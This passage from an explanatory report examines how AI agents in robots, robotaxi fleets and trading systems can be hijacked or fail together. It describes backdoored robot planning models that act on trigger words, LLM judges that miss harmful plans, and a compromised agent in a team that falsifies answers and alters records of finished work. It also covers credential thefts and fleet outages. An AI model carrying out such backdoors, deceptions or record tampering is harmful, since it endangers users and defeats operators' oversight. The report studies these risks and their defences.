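For vehicles, the evidence is more theoretical. Eslami and Yu describe a car with two AI agents, one that works out what the passenger wants and another that proposes how to drive. The car then checks each proposal against fixed rules on matters such as collision risk, acceleration and traffic law. They scored 15 kinds of threat from a list by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Each threat received one to four points each for its effect on safety, how hard it would be to detect, how long it would persist and how far it would distort the car's goals, for a total of 4 to 16.

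All 15 threats scored between 4 and 7 in a human-driven car whose agents had little influence. Every category scored higher when the car drove itself, and threats that corrupt an agent's memory or goals moved towards the top of the scale. The scores are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The method adds the four ratings with equal weight, so a threat with the lowest effect on safety could still total 13, which counts as high.

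The analysis of the fixed rules is more useful than the scores. An attacker who planted a false preference in the memory of the passenger's agent could influence every later trip. The rules would approve each trip, because they check whether a manoeuvre is safe and have no information about where the passenger wanted to go.

### Triggers hidden in the model

An attacker who gets access to a model before it is installed in a robot can build in harmful behaviour. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, Binghamton University, 2025) demonstrates this with models that plan household tasks. In their setup, robots share a large model on a central server, and each robot has a small set of parameters tuned for its own kind of work. The researchers contaminated only this tuning. The model produced normal plans until a request contained a chosen word, then produced a harmful plan.

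They tested seven models with two trigger words each, and the harmful plan appeared in 97% to 100% of the triggered requests. Without a trigger, the models performed correctly more than 99% of the time, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem. These figures count written plans, and all seven models were small by the standards of late 2026. In one demonstration on a real robot arm, they asked it to serve an apple, and it went for a toy hand with a toy knife.

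Unlike prompt injection, this attack requires the attacker to have a place in the supply chain, either providing the training data or doing the tuning. That may not be hard to get. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, warned that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and might use one trained by a third party (Van Wonderen, 2026, *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*). The missing check is on where the data and parameters came from. If an operator sent the same contaminated parameters to all its robots, every robot would have the trigger, though someone would still have to get the trigger word into each robot's instructions.

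In *PROTEA*, the Binghamton researchers also tested a defence in which a second language model judged each plan (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026). They inserted harmful behaviour into 750 harmless household plans, sometimes in consecutive steps and sometimes scattered among harmless ones. When given the whole plan at once, the six models they tried as judges caught between 51% and 96% of the harmful plans, and at least 90% of each model's alarms were correct.

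The team then had the judge consider one step at a time while keeping track of the state of the room. This helped the three weaker judges, but the other three raised many more false alarms. With Grok 3 Mini, the share of correct alarms fell from 93% to 69%. These judges flagged steps that merely looked suspicious on their own, or that were wasteful, such as throwing away clean towels. In a commercial fleet, each false alarm could stop a robot needlessly. Even the best judge in the tests missed about one harmful plan in 22.

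### One bad agent in a team

Agents also take instructions and results from one another, so an attacker who captures one may be able to influence the rest. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) measured this with teams of four language-model agents. Each agent held only part of the information needed for a task, did what it could and passed the remaining work to another. The researchers ran 20 tasks five times each, with one randomly chosen agent working for the attacker, as might happen after a prompt injection.

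The table shows how often the attack made the team fail a task it had solved without an attacker. It counts only the runs in which the work reached the bad agent.

| What the bad agent did | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a false answer to the user | 100% | 100% |
| Had another agent return a false answer | 86% | 91% |
| Passed on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Rewrote the user's task | 100% | 100% |
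| Altered the record of finished work | 43% | 56% |

With GPT-6.1 Sol, the work reached the bad agent in about 70% of runs, so even an attack that succeeded every time the agent received the work spoiled only about 70% of the tasks. The stronger model resisted better when the falsehood was introduced midway through the work, where later agents could still correct it. Other attacks targeted money or secrets instead of the answer. A bad agent could raise the operator's bill by making the team read 7.7 times as much text as usual, or extract about 94% of the relevant past tasks from another agent's memory.

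Laws and colleagues propose a signed record as a defence. Each agent signs every message it sends and includes a digital fingerprint of the previous message. If anyone later changes or removes a step, the fingerprints no longer match. The user also signs the original task, a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on it. Four of the 13 attacks broke these rules, and the other agents detected them while the task was still running. However, they could only narrow the blame to two agents.

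A signature proves who sent a message, not that the message is true. For the other nine attacks, the researchers gave the record to a separate language model and asked it to identify the bad agent. Across all 13 attacks, the defence included the bad agent among those it blamed 98% of the time. The rate fell to 83% for false intermediate results, which are also among the harder attacks for the team of agents to notice. The signatures added almost nothing to the running time.

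The auditing model was told that an attack had happened, so these figures don't show how often it would flag an innocent agent after an ordinary failure. The researchers also assumed that bad agents would not work together, and all the tasks used text, not machines. A later audit could help an operator find and remove a compromised agent, but a robot would already have acted by then.

A compromised agent could do harm in a fleet even if it controls no machine itself. Hatami and colleagues describe how such an agent can use tools it can't reach directly by delegating a request to another agent. The receiving agent needs to check whether the original requester was entitled to make the request. DJI's server lacked this same authorisation check.

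### How far the laboratory results carry over

None of these experiments attacked a working commercial fleet, so their success rates don't show how likely an attacker is to capture one. Most tested a language model that directly controlled a robot or its plans. Dedicated driving software steers a robotaxi, so text on a billboard has no obvious way to affect the steering. A car that uses a language model to interpret passengers' requests would be more exposed, though an attack would mainly affect where it goes.

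The effect of an attack also depends on how the model is connected to the motors. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) examined robots in which a language model reasons in ordinary text and then writes a structured command for other software to carry out. When the researchers contaminated only the reasoning, the text changed but the command still matched the user's request and the robot followed it, whereas contaminating the command itself made the robot carry out the attacker's order. The translation step gave some protection by accident, but an operator would be unwise to rely on it.

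Onboard limits help most against attacks that would injure someone. A rule capping a robot's speed near people applies whether the plan came from its operator or from a planted email, as long as the agent can't change the rule. In Sun and Zhang's joint-limit case, the agent could change the limit because it was in a file the agent could edit.

Such limits help much less when the harm comes from where the machines go or when they stop. The taxis sent to Fili would still have blocked the road if they had all kept to the speed limit and avoided collisions. A robot that halts whenever it hears a warning is also following its own safety rules, even if the warning comes from an attacker.

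The laboratory results probably apply best to household and companion robots. The talking toy Eiliko already runs on a language model, and a cap on speed or force would not limit what it says to a child.

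## Trading bots and agents that hold accounts

Anyone who holds a software agent's credentials can act as the agent in every connected account, because an online service usually can't distinguish the agent's requests from those of someone who copied its token.

An attacker can trick the agent into using its credentials, for example with planted instructions, or copy the credentials and use them directly. Switching off the agent stops the first attack, but copied tokens keep working until someone cancels them. In both cases the login looks normal, so the Korean lawyer 이 (2026) argues in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* that a company must check what an account is doing as well as who has logged in. He recommends separate permissions for viewing and changing data, and for drafting and sending, so that a tricked agent can do less damage.

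### One chat agent, hundreds of customers

Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, owned Drift, an AI chat agent that talked to potential buyers on its customers' websites. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their client records. These connections used OAuth tokens, which let one application act inside another without the user's password.

In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. The thefts ran from at least 8 to 18 August, according to Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. One token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift, a Google analyst said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds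 of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. The attackers automated the copying, so each additional victim took little effort.

The attackers took customer records, user lists and support cases, then searched them for passwords and keys to other services. The Hacker News reported that many of the victims were security and technology companies, whose credentials could have given access to their customers' systems. Google's incident-response firm, Mandiant, had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials when the story broke. The attackers deleted traces of their searches, but the logs survived, so victims could check what had happened.

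The attackers used the authority of Drift's agent without going through the agent, so they did not need to deceive its language model. Even the best possible defence against prompt injection would have made no difference.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and the attacks stopped. The two companies could do this without waiting for hundreds of customers to act. But the revocation came 12 days after the first known theft and couldn't recover the copied data. Any password in that data still worked until its owner changed it.

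Salesloft also underestimated the breach at first. It said customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but on 28 August Google reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection. They had used those tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked the email tokens and told Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the service as compromised. Some customers had connected other applications with keys they managed themselves, and Salesloft had to ask them to replace those keys.

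The 700 organisations are those the attackers could have reached, and Salesforce said the incident affected only a "small number of customers". The incident is still the clearest public case of one agent's credentials exposing many companies at once.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denied it.

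*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the company's report on the five-month attack. In June an engineer on the wallet team clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and persuaded him to download a test assignment, which contained malicious software, onto his work computer.

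On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, which helped them take over the computers of two colleagues who worked on wallets. One of those computers held a token that let its holder install software on Binance's systems. Nine days later the attackers used the stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

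Binance said that no private keys, the secrets that authorise cryptocurrency transfers, had leaked. The thieves apparently didn't need to copy the keys, because they could get Binance's own service to sign transfers for them.

It is unclear whether the attackers gave the AI tool instructions or exploited its connections to other machines. Either way, outsiders used the tool, so this was a hijack, but it was one step in the middle of a longer attack. The theft itself depended on a stolen token and a script.

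Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The tampered tool, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission were all familiar, and none required an AI model. Segal went too far in also calling it the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The Drift thefts had raised much the same question 14 months earlier, although those attackers used only the agent's tokens.

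Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, puts more of the blame on AI. The engineer tricked in June had been trying to install a tool for vibe coding, which means having an AI model write software from plain-language requests. But Binance replaced the engineer's computer months before the theft. The attackers kept only information about the team from June, which they might have found in other ways.

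Binance was slow to stop the unauthorised transfers, the last of which came nearly four hours after the first. Suspending withdrawals alone could not stop them all, and Binance had to create new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations, according to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

In the first four minutes, the thieves took 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency. At the price a few weeks later, about 92 cents, that would be worth roughly $215 million. Unless the price had collapsed in the meantime, most of the $6.3 billion was stolen after those first four minutes. If a way to cut off the signing service had already been in place, it could have saved most of the money even if staff had taken half an hour to use it.

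By 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The company promised to cover customers' losses and rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. The thieves moved the proceeds through about 12,000 wallets, switching to a new one every 25 seconds. Greig reported that the co-founder of the analysis firm Elliptic thought this was ordinary automation under human supervision, not the work of an AI agent.

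### Thefts from trading bots

A trading bot is a program that buys and sells for its owner. Many cryptocurrency bots run inside the messaging service Telegram and control the wallets they trade from, so one flaw in a bot's service can expose many customers.

In October 2026, thieves emptied 48 wallets linked to one such bot, Bloom, in less than two minutes. They took nearly $1 million from nine traders, according to Whale Alert's *Hackers steal nearly $1 million from 48 wallets* (2026). Bloom promised to repay the traders. It blamed a flaw in another company's module that let the thieves run their own code, and said they had not obtained the private keys. As at Binance, the thieves seem to have used the system's own authority to spend. The theft was probably too fast for an owner watching the account to react.

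On 24 November attackers gained access to 18 or 19 early accounts at the trading platform Bullpen. They sold $2.57 million of meme coins (tokens whose value depends mostly on online popularity) from the wallet of the well-known trader Ansem. CoinLab's *Bullpen hack explained* reports that the price of a token named after Ansem nearly halved.

AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency on X and controls a wallet. In March 2025 an intruder broke into the dashboard its operators used to manage it and queued replies that made it send out 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. The operators said the intruder had not manipulated the model. They moved the agent to new servers and replaced its keys. The sum was small, but the case is a direct example of an attacker using an operator's dashboard to make an AI agent hand over money.

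Some owners try to limit the danger by giving a bot a key that can trade but can't withdraw. This offers limited protection, because a thief who gets the key can still take money out through losing trades. In 2022, someone leaked keys belonging to customers of the trading service 3Commas. Thieves used them to make the victims' accounts trade little-known coins at bad prices.

Attackers can also take money from bots without breaking into them. US prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of taking about $25 million from automated traders on the Ethereum network in about 12 seconds in April 2023. Prosecutors said the brothers offered trades as bait and then tampered with the block of transactions that contained them. The defence described this as a legitimate strategy against bots that were preying on other traders. A jury failed to reach a verdict in November 2025, so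 whether this was theft remains disputed.

A theft can involve a fake trading agent rather than a hijacked one. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a program that lured victims by posing as an AI trading agent and replaced their browser wallets with fakes that sent the passwords to the thieves.

### A faulty program and a false message

A trading system can lose large sums without any attacker, as happened at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, in 2012. According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician installed new trading software on only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and a new type of customer order activated it.

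The old function was meant to break a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when it had bought or sold enough. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that kept count, so the function never stopped. On the morning of 1 August, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes.

Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which left the old function running on all eight. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule.

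A hijacked trading system could lose money as quickly as Knight's did, but the attacker would not automatically profit. Knight's money went to whoever was on the other side of its trades. A thief would have to take that side, as the 3Commas thieves did, but a saboteur or extortionist would not need to.

False news can trigger trades by programs that nobody has hacked. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by just under 1% within minutes, erasing about $136 billion of market value. The index recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the story. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, claimed responsibility.

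Many observers blamed programs that read the news and trade on it, and the speed of the fall fits that explanation. But human traders read Twitter too, so it isn't possible to say how much of the selling was automatic. The attack resembles the Moscow taxi jam because hackers supplied one false input and many independent systems responded to it together. Today's agents can read almost any web page, so an attacker could corrupt many more sources.

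### Theft, manipulation and disruption

Attackers have stolen money through hijacked agents and bots. The AIXBT and Bloom thefts are direct examples. The Binance theft is by far the largest, if one counts a case in which an AI tool was only one part of the attack.

There is no well-documented case of someone hijacking AI agents in order to move a price. To profit from doing so, an attacker would need to control enough money to move the price and hold a position that gains when it moves. The fall in the Ansem token's price looks like a side effect of thieves selling what they had stolen, and perhaps of news of the theft.

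In 2025 criminals broke into thousands of ordinary people's online brokerage accounts in Japan and used many of them to buy thinly traded shares, which pushed up prices. Japan's Financial Services Agency counted more than ¥500 billion of unauthorised buying and selling in the first five months of the year. A hijacked agent with permission to trade would be as useful for this as a stolen customer password. Its owner might also take longer to notice, since unexpected trades are less suspicious from a program that trades all day.

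Nobody is known to have disrupted a whole market through hijacked agents. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that even the Binance theft, which closed the exchange for several days, did not significantly lower the price of Bitcoin, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. The Associated Press hoax did move a whole market, but the attackers hijacked a news account rather than trading agents, and the effect lasted only minutes.

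### Agents that act alike, and circuit breakers

Financial authorities have worried less about hijacked agents than about uncompromised ones behaving too similarly. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models and data could take similar positions and then sell at the same time in a crisis. It also said a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and help cause it, without anyone intending this. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, focused on how heavily firms depend on a few AI suppliers. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests.

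These concerns also apply to hijacking. If hundreds of firms used trading agents built on one supplier's model, someone who corrupted that model could push them all in the same direction. The agents would not need to communicate, just as the taxi drivers in Moscow did not. But there is little direct evidence about how such an attack would unfold. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had tested attacks and published their materials. Most of those 22 tested single agents, and fewer dealt with threats to whole systems.

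Limits that apply to every trader, human or not, could contain such an attack. Circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too far. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Single stocks pause for five minutes if their price stays outside a set band. Margin limits cap how much a trader can hold relative to the money they have put up, so an attacker who captures an agent with a $1 million account can't sell $1 billion of shares. A broker can also cut off an account with unusual activity.

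Short halts seem to help during a rush of automatic selling. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, much of that within minutes. Trading in one important futures contract paused for five seconds just before prices began to recover. The pause gave buyers time to return, and most of the loss disappeared the same afternoon. Prices should recover more easily from a hijack that made agents sell for no good reason than from a crash with a real cause, because investors would have reason to buy once they realised what had happened.

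But circuit breakers respond to prices, regardless of who is losing money. The index fell by less than 1% after the Associated Press hoax, far too little to trigger a market-wide halt. Knight nearly went bankrupt even though the wider market did not crash. Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds made many funds harder to value because some of the shares they held had stopped trading.

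Margin limits have a similar weakness. When prices fall, brokers and exchanges sell the positions of customers who can no longer cover their losses, which pushes prices down further. On 10 and 11 October 2025, this process closed more than $19 billion of leveraged cryptocurrency bets in about a day, without a hijack. If an attacker could start a fall, margin limits might then cause much of the remaining selling.

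An attack using hijacked trading bots looks likely to be contained on American stock exchanges, though it could still ruin an individual firm before any halt began. Cryptocurrency markets are less protected because they trade around the clock on many separate exchanges, with no circuit breaker that covers them all. Most of the known thefts from trading bots have also happened in these markets.

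## When a whole fleet stops at once

A pause in share trading gives buyers time to return, but a robotaxi that pauses on an expressway leaves its passenger in the path of traffic. Stopping is often safe for a single car in trouble, and operators usually treat it as the safe response, but it is much less safe when a hundred cars stop together. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault disables many units at once because they share the same part, software or service.

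### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 on a Tuesday evening, police in Wuhan began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) described some cars stopped in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

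A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Later accounts range from 80 to several hundred. The higher figure comes from DigiTimes, which also reported that China temporarily stopped issuing new robotaxi permits afterwards. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so the officer's figure is roughly a tenth of the local fleet. The fault may have affected more cars, since the public would mainly have reported those that were in the way.

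Passengers could open the doors, but some didn't want to step out into fast traffic. Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Wang (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Lu's app still showed the trip as active and that nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". Luka, a livestreamer stuck on an expressway, reached customer service after more than a dozen attempts, and they asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safe place, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

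The emergency button in the cars worked for some passengers and failed for others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one passenger whose car screen showed that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, but the passenger then used the button, got an answer within seconds and was able to walk away. Another passenger said the system repeatedly cut off their emergency calls and that they rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). An overloaded support centre would explain this pattern, though a network fault could also have cut off some of the calls.

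Videos showed other vehicles running into the backs of stationary robotaxis. Police reported no injuries.

### What is known about the cause

In a preliminary assessment, Wuhan's police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" but did not say which system had failed. All the more specific explanations come from people outside the investigation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's central service than suffered a fault in their driving software. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspected either a problem with cloud communication or a weakness in the algorithms, and thought the cars had responded with a "safe stop". In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated the lost cloud connection as fact but named no source.

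On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau said the findings would be made public. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not disclosed the cause, and no official finding appears to have been published since. No published evidence points to an attacker, but outsiders can't rule one out without knowing the cause.

A lost connection is still the best guess, because it fits both the "network issue" message and the way so many cars stopped together. Lu's car left the main carriageway once the emergency system had responded, so at least one of the stranded cars could still drive and may have been waiting for an instruction. If Zhu is right, the cars stopped where they were because they lost the central service they shared, or the link to it.

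Recovery that night was slow because staff and police had to reach each car on roads that the cars were blocking. Residents could order rides again in a few outlying districts in August, about four months after the outage, but FintecDaily reported that users in one of them, Caidian, waited a long time without any car accepting their orders.

Apollo Go had already had smaller failures in Wuhan. According to FintecDaily, several of its cars stopped and caused congestion in July 2024, and the company suspended service in August because of a map fault.

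### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Three months before the Wuhan outage, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car also sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

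The cars operated well at first. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors, at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that more cars sent confirmation requests as the blackout continued into the evening, which overloaded the assistants. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many waited in the road for a reply.

The best figures are Waymo's own, quoted in a filing titled *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the outage area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, an average of about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

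Simple arithmetic shows why the queue grew. If all 829 cars asked for help at once and each answer took one minute, Waymo's 70 or so assistants would need about 12 minutes to clear the queue, even if they ignored every other city. By then, the first cars answered would have reached another dark junction.

In 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to fetch it. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, according to KQED. The company knew of two that emergency workers had moved, while the city had records of at least four.

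That evening, a stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew heading to an active fire. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency-services hotline, and one employee spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Eventually the mayor, Daniel Lurie, phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The transport agency says a similar problem in June 2025 also took a message from the mayor to resolve.

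The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because staff had more urgent work than writing reports, but warns that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves. Reports of stops still peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. People may have reported some stops late, but the timing suggests that a stop order doesn't clear the streets quickly even when the company fully controls its fleet.

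The safety researcher Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025), not a software failure in the cars. That seems partly right, since the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do. But the software in every car was written to ask for confirmation, and Waymo has since changed it. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that the cars cross dark junctions without asking for confirmation.

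This should prevent the same queue from forming again, but it also makes the cars' behaviour at junctions depend on another central message. A mistaken message could affect every car in the area. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars would respond properly to an earthquake. An earthquake would be harder to handle than a blackout because it could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights. Tech Brew reported that the mobile network also failed during the December blackout, which may have slowed some of the cars' requests.

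The difference between the two cities is more likely due to Waymo's central service than to its remote staff. The service kept working, so most cars eventually got an answer and the company could order the rest to park. The Next Web credits the remote staff, who were available to help, and contrasts this with Baidu's fully driverless cars. But Waymo's cars are driverless too, Apollo Go also has remote drivers, and in San Francisco the remote staff were the bottleneck.

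### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

Airlines had a correlated failure in the computers they use to run their business less than two years before The Next Web called such failures a risk without "analogue in conventional transport".

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies use to detect intruders on their computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file specifying what the software should look for. The software was set up for 20 pieces of information, but the new file made it try to read a twenty-first, which did not exist. This crashed the computers because that part of the software runs at the core of Windows, where an error can bring down the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that the file disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all those running Windows. They included machines at hospitals, banks and airlines, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over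 five days.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but most of the others crashed each time they restarted, before they could download a correction. Technicians often had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had crashed as well. CrowdStrike said about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were back online ten days later.

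CrowdStrike let customers delay installing new versions of its program so they could first see whether a version caused trouble elsewhere. But it sent detection files to everyone at once, because the files were supposed to be routine data and customers wanted quick protection from new threats. The company later began releasing these files in stages too. A robotaxi operator could make the same mistake by testing its driving software carefully but sending maps or road-closure notices to every car without a trial.

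### Four ways for a fleet to fail together

| Failure mode | Example | Shared part | What the units did | What slowed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Wuhan (probable) | Central service or the link to it | Stopped in their lanes | Staff had to get to individual cars through blocked traffic |
| Bad update | CrowdStrike | File sent to every customer | Crashed on every restart | The repair could not arrive by the same route as the fault |
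| Overloaded assistants | San Francisco | One pool of remote staff | Waited for an answer | Cars sent new requests while older ones were still waiting |
| Same wrong response everywhere | Wuhan and San Francisco | A rule in every car's software | Did something cautious that was harmless in one car | Operators had to change the rule across the fleet |

These failures tend to occur together, and when every car responds the same way, a manageable fault can block a city. Losing the central service would have mattered much less in Wuhan if the cars had driven to the roadside on their own. Waymo's assistants could have kept up if the cars had not all followed the same cautious rule.

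Human drivers also encounter dark traffic lights and dead phones. Some behave badly and a few cause crashes, but they are very unlikely to all stop and wait for permission. After the Wuhan outage, Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, told the BBC that driverless cars might be safer on average and "still go wrong in completely new ways", as quoted by The Next Web.

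The vehicles in a fleet also share their human backup. At Waymo, the surge in requests that delayed answers to the cars also delayed answers to emergency workers, according to San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA). Each stranded car can prompt several calls, from its passenger, the police and other drivers, so the phone lines can become overloaded when people most need them.

### Stops that somebody ordered

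Many commercial machines can be stopped remotely, and in at least two cases during the war in Ukraine someone deliberately stopped machines this way.

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some of it travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. The report relied on an unnamed Ukrainian contact and did not make clear whether the dealer or the manufacturer had sent the command.

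Few people objected to that use. But the lock prevents whoever is in the driver's seat from starting the machine, so it would work just as well against a farmer at harvest time. The owner's protection depends on who can send the command and how the company checks it. The lock also did not recover the harvesters, which the thieves could still have sold for parts.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers hijacked and disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe that used the satellite company Viasat's KA-SAT network. According to Viasat, the attackers entered through a misconfigured remote-access system and reached the part of the network that managed the modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

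An outsider gained the network operators' power to shut down the modems. Viasat could not send a fix to modems that had lost their connection, so by the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors.

This attack also cut the German manufacturer Enercon's remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines that used the satellite service. Unlike the cars in Wuhan, the turbines kept running under their own automatic control. Enercon couldn't monitor or reset them remotely, which would have become a problem if they had developed faults. Operating a turbine is simpler than driving a car among pedestrians, but the case shows that a machine doesn't always have to stop immediately when it loses its connection.

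In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, tested whether manufacturers could remotely stop two electric buses, one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and one from the Dutch company VDL. The tests took place inside a mountain, away from outside signals. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this access extended to the systems controlling the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely.

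Ruter did not find that Yutong had ever used this access to stop a bus, or that anyone could drive the bus remotely. Yutong said that it used vehicle data for maintenance and followed local law. The evidence shows an update channel with deep access to the vehicle's systems, which many modern vehicles also have, including those of Western companies. Press reports of a Chinese "kill switch" in Norwegian buses made it sound as though there was a plan to use this capability.

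The finding still matters, because a manufacturer's good intentions do not protect a bus from someone who breaks into the manufacturer's systems. Ruter said it could isolate the buses by removing the SIM card that connects them to the mobile network. That works for a bus with a driver, although the bus can then no longer receive remote updates. A robotaxi operator couldn't do the same, since its cars need the connection to receive trips, and any that stop when they lose it would block the road.

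### What an attacker would change

Most of these cases involved no attacker, but they show how machines behave after losing a shared service, and much of that behaviour would be the same in an attack. A car that stops when its connection fails will probably do so whether a cable broke or an intruder shut down the server. Accidents also show how long staff take to reach the cars and whether the emergency line works, which is hard to learn any other way because no operator would deliberately strand a hundred passengers on an expressway.

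Recovering from an attack that caused a similar stop would probably take at least as long as recovering from these accidents. CrowdStrike knew within about an hour which file was at fault, and nobody was trying to put it back. After a hijack, the operator first has to work out which of its systems it can trust. Waymo got its cars off the streets with an order from its central service. An operator whose server had been captured might have to shut down that service to remove the intruder, and would then lose its best means of moving the cars.

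An attacker can also choose when to stop a fleet, and could do more harm with the same number of stopped cars by waiting for a major emergency. The fire that caused the San Francisco blackout happened by chance on a Saturday afternoon, and the Wuhan outage began after the evening rush. The Viasat attackers, by contrast, acted just before the invasion of Ukraine, when Ukrainians most needed to communicate.

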